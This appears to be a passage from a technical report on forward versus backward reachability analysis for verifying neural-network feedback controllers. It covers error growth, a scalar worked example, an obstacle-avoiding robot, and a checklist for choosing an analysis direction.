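The DeepReach baseline already included the exact boundary condition. All methods trained for only 15,000 epochs on the two pursuit problems, compared with 110,000 iterations in Bansal and Tomlin's experiment, so DeepReach might improve with longer training. The collisions in the six-variable problem show that ConDR is not reliably safe either.

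If no point violates the second condition by more than δ, the set {V_θ ≤ δt} still contains the whole tube. Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 samples, and their estimate bounds the violation on 99% of the sampled region with 99.9% confidence. The theorem requires the bound to hold on the whole region, so the enlarged set is not certified.

Jang and Xiao train toward the same two conditions, but their network also takes the positions of nearby obstacles as input, so it does not need retraining when the obstacles change. For a simple car with three state variables, preparing a new scene took at most 10 milliseconds, compared with 53 to 248 milliseconds for a grid solver and 10 to 48 minutes for DeepReach. In nine types of scene, the network recovered 97% to nearly 100% of the true safe set on average, with no collisions and no unsafe states classified as safe beyond the grid's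 tolerance. certFNO, a certified method that Muenprasitivej and Aksaray published earlier in 2026, classified no unsafe states as safe in seven of these types of scene, but recovered only 69% to 95% of the safe set in those seven.

The network takes at most six obstacles as input and merges any others into larger ones, which is safe in principle but makes its estimates more conservative. With the car, it failed only in crowded scenes where obstacles were merged. A quadrotor with ten state variables collided in 0.004% of simulations among sparse obstacles and 0.16% among dense ones, compared with 0.10% and 0.29% using DeepReach. In the dense scenes, the network recovered only 79% of the reference safe set. Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee because they checked the second condition only empirically, and they leave its formal verification to future work.

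## When working backward avoids error growth and when it does not

For a loop with fixed behaviour, exact forward analysis and exact backward analysis always give the same safety verdict. Mitchell proves this from the fact that a collision is a single trajectory with one end in the initial set I and the other in the unsafe set T. In the notation of this report,

Fᵗ(I) ∩ T ≠ ∅ if and only if Pₜ(T) ∩ I ≠ ∅

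because both sides mean that some x in I has Fᵗ(x) in T. The closed-loop map doesn't need an inverse for this. The result also holds with disturbances, provided both analyses allow for every possible one. If a forward method proves a loop safe and a backward method doesn't, or the other way round, the approximations are responsible.

The result assumes that the plant's dynamics don't change over time. If they do, a backward set applies to only one arrival time, and Mitchell points out that safety requirements rarely specify when a failure would occur. Forward analysis is often more convenient for such plants because the starting time is usually known. Adding a clock to the state removes the problem but adds a dimension.

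### Contraction forward is expansion backward

Mitchell argues against working backward because it can amplify small errors that an algorithm has already made. For a continuous-time plant ẋ = g(x), let G be the matrix of partial derivatives of g. A small error δ in the state changes at the rate Gδ, so if G is constant, the error after time t is e^(Gt)δ. Eigenvalues of G with negative real parts make the error shrink. Reversing time replaces G with −G and flips the sign of every eigenvalue, so an error that would shrink by a factor of 1,000 going forward grows by the same factor going backward.

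Floating-point rounding is one source of such errors. Mitchell's slides also count replacing a true set with a larger one of a convenient shape, as every box in this report does. Error growth depends on which set the analyst wants, so running a forward algorithm on the time-reversed plant doesn't avoid it.

The main example is a toggle circuit, an electronic circuit whose output has twice the period of its input. Greenstreet had already used forward reachability to verify that a chain of these circuits works as a counter. Mitchell computed the eigenvalues along a simulated run and found real parts of around −1,000 or lower, even after rescaling time by a factor of 10⁻⁸ to suit the speed of the circuit. Forward errors therefore die out almost at once, while backward errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, within the simulated time. A backward set would fill the whole operating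 region long before that and be useless for verification. Mitchell infers the backward error growth from the eigenvalues and reports no backward run.

Sudden jumps in the state can have the same effect. In Mitchell's model of a block rocking from side to side, each impact multiplies one state variable by a factor ρ, so going backward divides that variable by ρ. With ρ = 0.8, ten impacts multiply an error by about 9, which is tolerable. A block of soft material might have ρ = 0.001, and then a single impact multiplies the error by 1,000.

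Mitchell cautions that the sensitivity results may not apply to discrete systems, where approximation errors are of a different kind. A neural feedback loop has discrete time steps but a continuous state, and each step acts much like one of the block's impacts. The effect does carry over to such loops, as the simplest possible one shows.

### Ten steps of a scalar loop

Take x⁺ = ax and suppose that the analysis adds e to the width w of an interval at every step. The width then changes as follows:

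- forward: w⁺ = |a|w + e
- backward: w⁺ = w/|a| + e

If r is the growth factor in the chosen direction (|a| or 1/|a|), the width after N steps is

rᴺw + e(1 + r + … + rᴺ⁻¹)

The first term is the true width and the rest is added error. The table uses w = 1, e = 0.1 and ten steps.

| Case | True width | Added error | Computed width | Error as a share of the true width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 forward, or a = 2 backward | 0.00098 | 0.1998 | 0.201 | about 20,500% |
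| a = 0.5 backward, or a = 2 forward | 1,024 | 102.3 | 1,126.3 | 10% |

For a = 0.5, the backward interval is more than 5,000 times as wide as the forward one, but 1,024 of its 1,126.3 units are the true width of the set of states that reach the target. An exact method would report that width too. The absolute error is 512 times larger backward than forward, while the relative error is about 2,000 times smaller.

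Neither kind of error is what the analyst cares about, which is whether the safety check passes. Let T = [−0.5, 0.5], keep a = 0.5, and let the system start in an interval of width 1 centred at some positive c. It is outside T at step 10 if c is greater than 512.5. An approximate check needs a larger c before it can prove this:

| Error added at each step | Exact | Forward check | Backward check |
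|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 512.5 | 614.8 | 563.7 |
| 10% of the current width | 512.5 | 513.3 | 1,328.5 |

With a fixed error, the backward check does better than the forward one, even though its interval is very wide. The loop shrinks distances by a factor of 1,024 over ten steps, so a backward error of 102.3 in the starting position corresponds to only 0.0999 at the end, half the forward error. In general, the backward error measured at the end is |a| times the forward error, and this difference gives little reason to prefer either direction.

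Mitchell's warning applies to the second row. If the error is proportional to the width, computing in the direction in which sets expand produces larger errors at every step, and these don't cancel when the analyst converts them to the same scale. Neural feedback loops are closer to this case. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −h to h, CROWN's upper line lies h/2 above the function at the bend, so doubling the range doubles the gap. A box that encloses a slanted set also includes extra space in proportion to its size. For a smoothly curved plant, by contrast, the error of a single chord grows roughly with the square of the interval's length.

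Strong contraction is therefore a good reason to work forward with the usual relaxations, but a wide backward set does not by itself mean the error is large.

The choice between forward and backward analysis is also usually less clear than it is for a scalar loop. For the plant that maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁, x₂/2), errors grow in x₁ when working forward and in x₂ when working backward.

### Paths that split around an obstacle

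The best evidence for working backward comes from the robot at the start of this report, which passes above or below an obstacle. An obstacle-avoiding controller sends nearby states to opposite sides of the obstacle, so trajectories spread apart forward in time and converge backward in time.

Rober and colleagues modelled the robot as a point in the plane whose position changes by its commanded velocity each second. The obstacle is a square with opposite corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). They trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons on 100,000 samples of a vector field that steers the robot around the obstacle. Robots coming from the left pass above the obstacle if they are above the horizontal axis and below the obstacle if they are below the axis. At a horizontal position of −5, the field's vertical speed jumps from about −0.47 to 0.47 across the axis. Any set of starting states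 that straddles the axis there, however thin, is at least 0.94 metres tall one second later.

When the robot started in a one-metre square centred at (−5, 1), every run went above the obstacle. The forward boxes fitted the runs tightly and proved safety. With the square centred at (−5, 0), the runs split around the obstacle and the forward check failed. Tighter bounds on the network could not have helped, because even the smallest box around the robot's true positions covers the obstacle.

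The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and never touched the starting square, so HyBReach-LP proved that the robot is safe. It used 12 guided partitions and took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward analysis that failed. In an earlier version of the experiment, BReach-LP also succeeded, taking 2.35 seconds for nine steps.

The sets stay small because of how this controller behaves. Rober and colleagues also trained a faulty version on data that steered robots along one diagonal toward the obstacle. The fifth and sixth backward sets then reached the starting square, this time centred at (−5, 1), and a simulated robot hit the obstacle after six seconds.

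### Can splitting rescue the forward analysis?

If the analyst split the starting square along the learned decision boundary and followed each part separately, there would be one box for each route, and neither box would cover the obstacle. Rober and colleagues note that the split would have to follow the boundary perfectly, which is difficult in practice. The training field switches at the axis, but the network only approximates that field, so its own boundary can be slightly off and slightly curved. A cell that lies across the network's boundary spreads over both routes again.

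Continuity makes the task even harder. A ReLU network is continuous, and a continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set, so the robot's exact forward set never splits in two. A thin strip of states always joins the upper route to the lower one, and the analysis has to show that this strip also misses the obstacle. Under the training field, a robot exactly on the axis slows to rest at (−2, 0), one metre short of the obstacle, so the strip bends around in front of the obstacle. Following the strip takes many small cells, and the cells near the boundary stretch most at every step.

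Still, this argument is about the amount of computation, and newer forward methods have better ways of splitting. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a forward method based on branch and bound. It writes all the time steps as one graph and computes linear bounds through the whole graph on a graphics processor. Where the bounds are too loose, it can split the starting set, the on/off state of a neuron, or the state at a later time step. Splitting the state at a later time step matters most for the robot, because an analyst could make the cuts after the two routes have moved well apart, for example along the edges of the obstacle, without knowing where in the starting square the decision boundary lies.

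Another solution is to use a nonconvex shape, such as a hybrid zonotope, which can represent both routes and the strip between them without filling in the gap. Zhang and Xu compute exact sets of this form both forward and backward. When the sets are exact, the robot example is no reason to expect a more precise result from working backward.

The experiment therefore shows the limits of forward methods that keep one convex set per step, but not that forward analysis in general fails on split paths. The backward method produces a proof in two seconds without searching for the right place to cut the starting set. Running CLIPPER on the same robot would show whether that is still an advantage.

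### When one backward step settles every horizon

Each state in P₁(T) either enters T from outside or is already in T and stays there for another step. A controller that pushes the robot away from the obstacle removes the first group and most of the second.

For this ground robot, the obstacle's backprojection set can't be empty, at least if we ignore the edges of the operating region, although Rober and colleagues write that it is empty in the ideal case, where the controller always avoids the obstacle. The robot's next position is x + π(x), where π is continuous and the control limits bound its output. For any position y, the map from x to y − π(x) is therefore continuous and takes a large enough disc around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map has a fixed point x, which means that x + π(x) = y. Every position therefore has a predecessor, including those inside the obstacle.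 With a good controller, all predecessors of positions inside the obstacle are also inside it.

If the outer set P̄₁ lies inside T, a system that starts outside T never enters it, so the backward computation can stop after one step, as in the quadrotor test. To see why, suppose F(x) were in T for some x outside T. Then x would belong to P₁(T) and hence to P̄₁. Since P̄₁ lies inside T, x would also be in T, which is a contradiction.

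Rober and colleagues state this as a corollary and say that it makes T an invariant set. The word "invariant" can mislead, because a robot inside T can leave it, whereas no trajectory can leave the complement of T.

In the running example, a safety proof can depend on how tight the bounds are. If we widen the unsafe set from [1, 2] to [0.4, 2], the exact set P₁(T) is [0.45, 1.25], which lies inside the unsafe set. CROWN's first pass over the backreachable set gives [−0.156, 1.25], which doesn't. A second pass over that smaller interval gives [0.403, 1.25], which lies just inside and proves that the system never enters the unsafe set from any state outside it. Everett and colleagues relied on the same kind of refinement for the ground robot.

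Three conditions limit what such a proof covers:

- Like other backward proofs, it doesn't cover trajectories that leave the operating region and come back.
- Like the ACAS Xu proof, it doesn't cover the motion between time steps. The training field commands up to one metre per second in each coordinate, so a robot could clip a corner of the obstacle unnoticed.
- The target set has to include every state that counts as a collision. In the published quadrotor test, it limits each velocity component to between −1 and 1. A quadrotor that flies through the same space faster than that is outside the target set, and the proof doesn't rule it out.

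Containment can also occur later in the analysis. By a more general lemma in the same paper, if an outer set lies inside an exact backprojection set from fewer steps back, the sets computed up to that point contain all the remaining ones. Exact sets other than T are rarely available. In a concrete analysis, an earlier outer set can replace the exact one because each set contains all predecessors of the one before it. This fails in a symbolic analysis, whose extra constraints may have removed some of those predecessors.

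Forward analysis can stop early for the same reason. If a concrete forward set lies inside an earlier one, the sets computed so far contain every future state. In the scalar loop with a = 0.5, an interval of width 1 around zero shrinks to width 0.6 after one padded step, so the analysis can stop after one step. Containment is most likely in the direction the loop contracts, which is usually forward for a stabilizing controller.

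### Where backward error enters

The largest source of error specific to the backward direction is the relaxation domain. A forward method relaxes the network or the plant over the set it has just computed, whereas a backward method has to start from the backreachable set or the whole operating region.

Allowing unrealistic speeds makes the relaxation error worse. If an obstacle covers positions from −1 to 1 metres on a line, vehicles with a constant speed of up to V metres per step can start up to 1 + 5V metres from the origin and be in the obstacle five steps later. That is 6 metres for V = 1 and 51 metres for V = 10. The fast states belong in the backprojection set, and if the set were exact, they would not affect the safety check, because an initial set of realistic states would not contain them. But the relaxation has to cover the fast vehicles, which makes it looser for the slow ones.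 An engineer who knows the vehicle's real top speed can reduce this error without changing the algorithm.

Using boxes and repeatedly replacing one set with another cause error in both forward and backward analysis. The two differ in how fast the closed loop then magnifies that error, as in the scalar example.

### A test before choosing a direction

If the controller is supposed to repel the system from the unsafe set, it makes sense to compute one refined backward step first. The result may lie inside the unsafe set, and then the work is finished. Otherwise, simulation can help with the choice, because it can prove that a particular kind of safety check will fail:

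1. Simulate many runs from the initial set and draw the smallest box around the states at each time step. If one of these boxes touches the unsafe set, no forward method that keeps a single box per step can prove safety, because its box has to contain the sampled one.
2. Sample states from the operating region, simulate them, and keep those that are in the unsafe set after exactly t steps. Draw the smallest box around their starting states for each t. If one of these boxes touches the initial set, no backward method that keeps a single box per step can succeed.
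3. If both directions are still possible, multiply the slope matrices of the closed-loop map along some of the runs. The largest factor by which the product stretches a vector estimates how fast forward errors grow. One divided by the smallest factor does the same for backward errors. Use runs from the initial set for the forward estimate and runs that enter the unsafe set for the backward one.
4. Compute one or two steps in each direction, and compare the time taken and the size of each computed box relative to the sampled one.

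For the ground robot with the divided paths, an analyst can use the first check to rule out a single forward box per step within seconds, whichever relaxation they planned to use. For a loop like the toggle circuit, the third check would give them a reason not to work backward.

Passing the first two checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because the samples can miss extreme states. The second check also takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables, as it did for BURNS on the Attitude system. Sampling only from the backreachable set makes this check easier.

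The growth estimates don't replace the fourth step, because they leave out the size of the error made at each step and the solver's running time. FABRIC's mixed results on its three benchmarks show how much that time can vary between plants.

If both single-box checks fail, the analyst can split one of the sets, use a shape other than a box, or run the forward and backward analyses toward each other. For the last option, a sensible meeting point is the step m at which the sampled forward box after m steps is furthest from the sampled backward boxes for the remaining steps.
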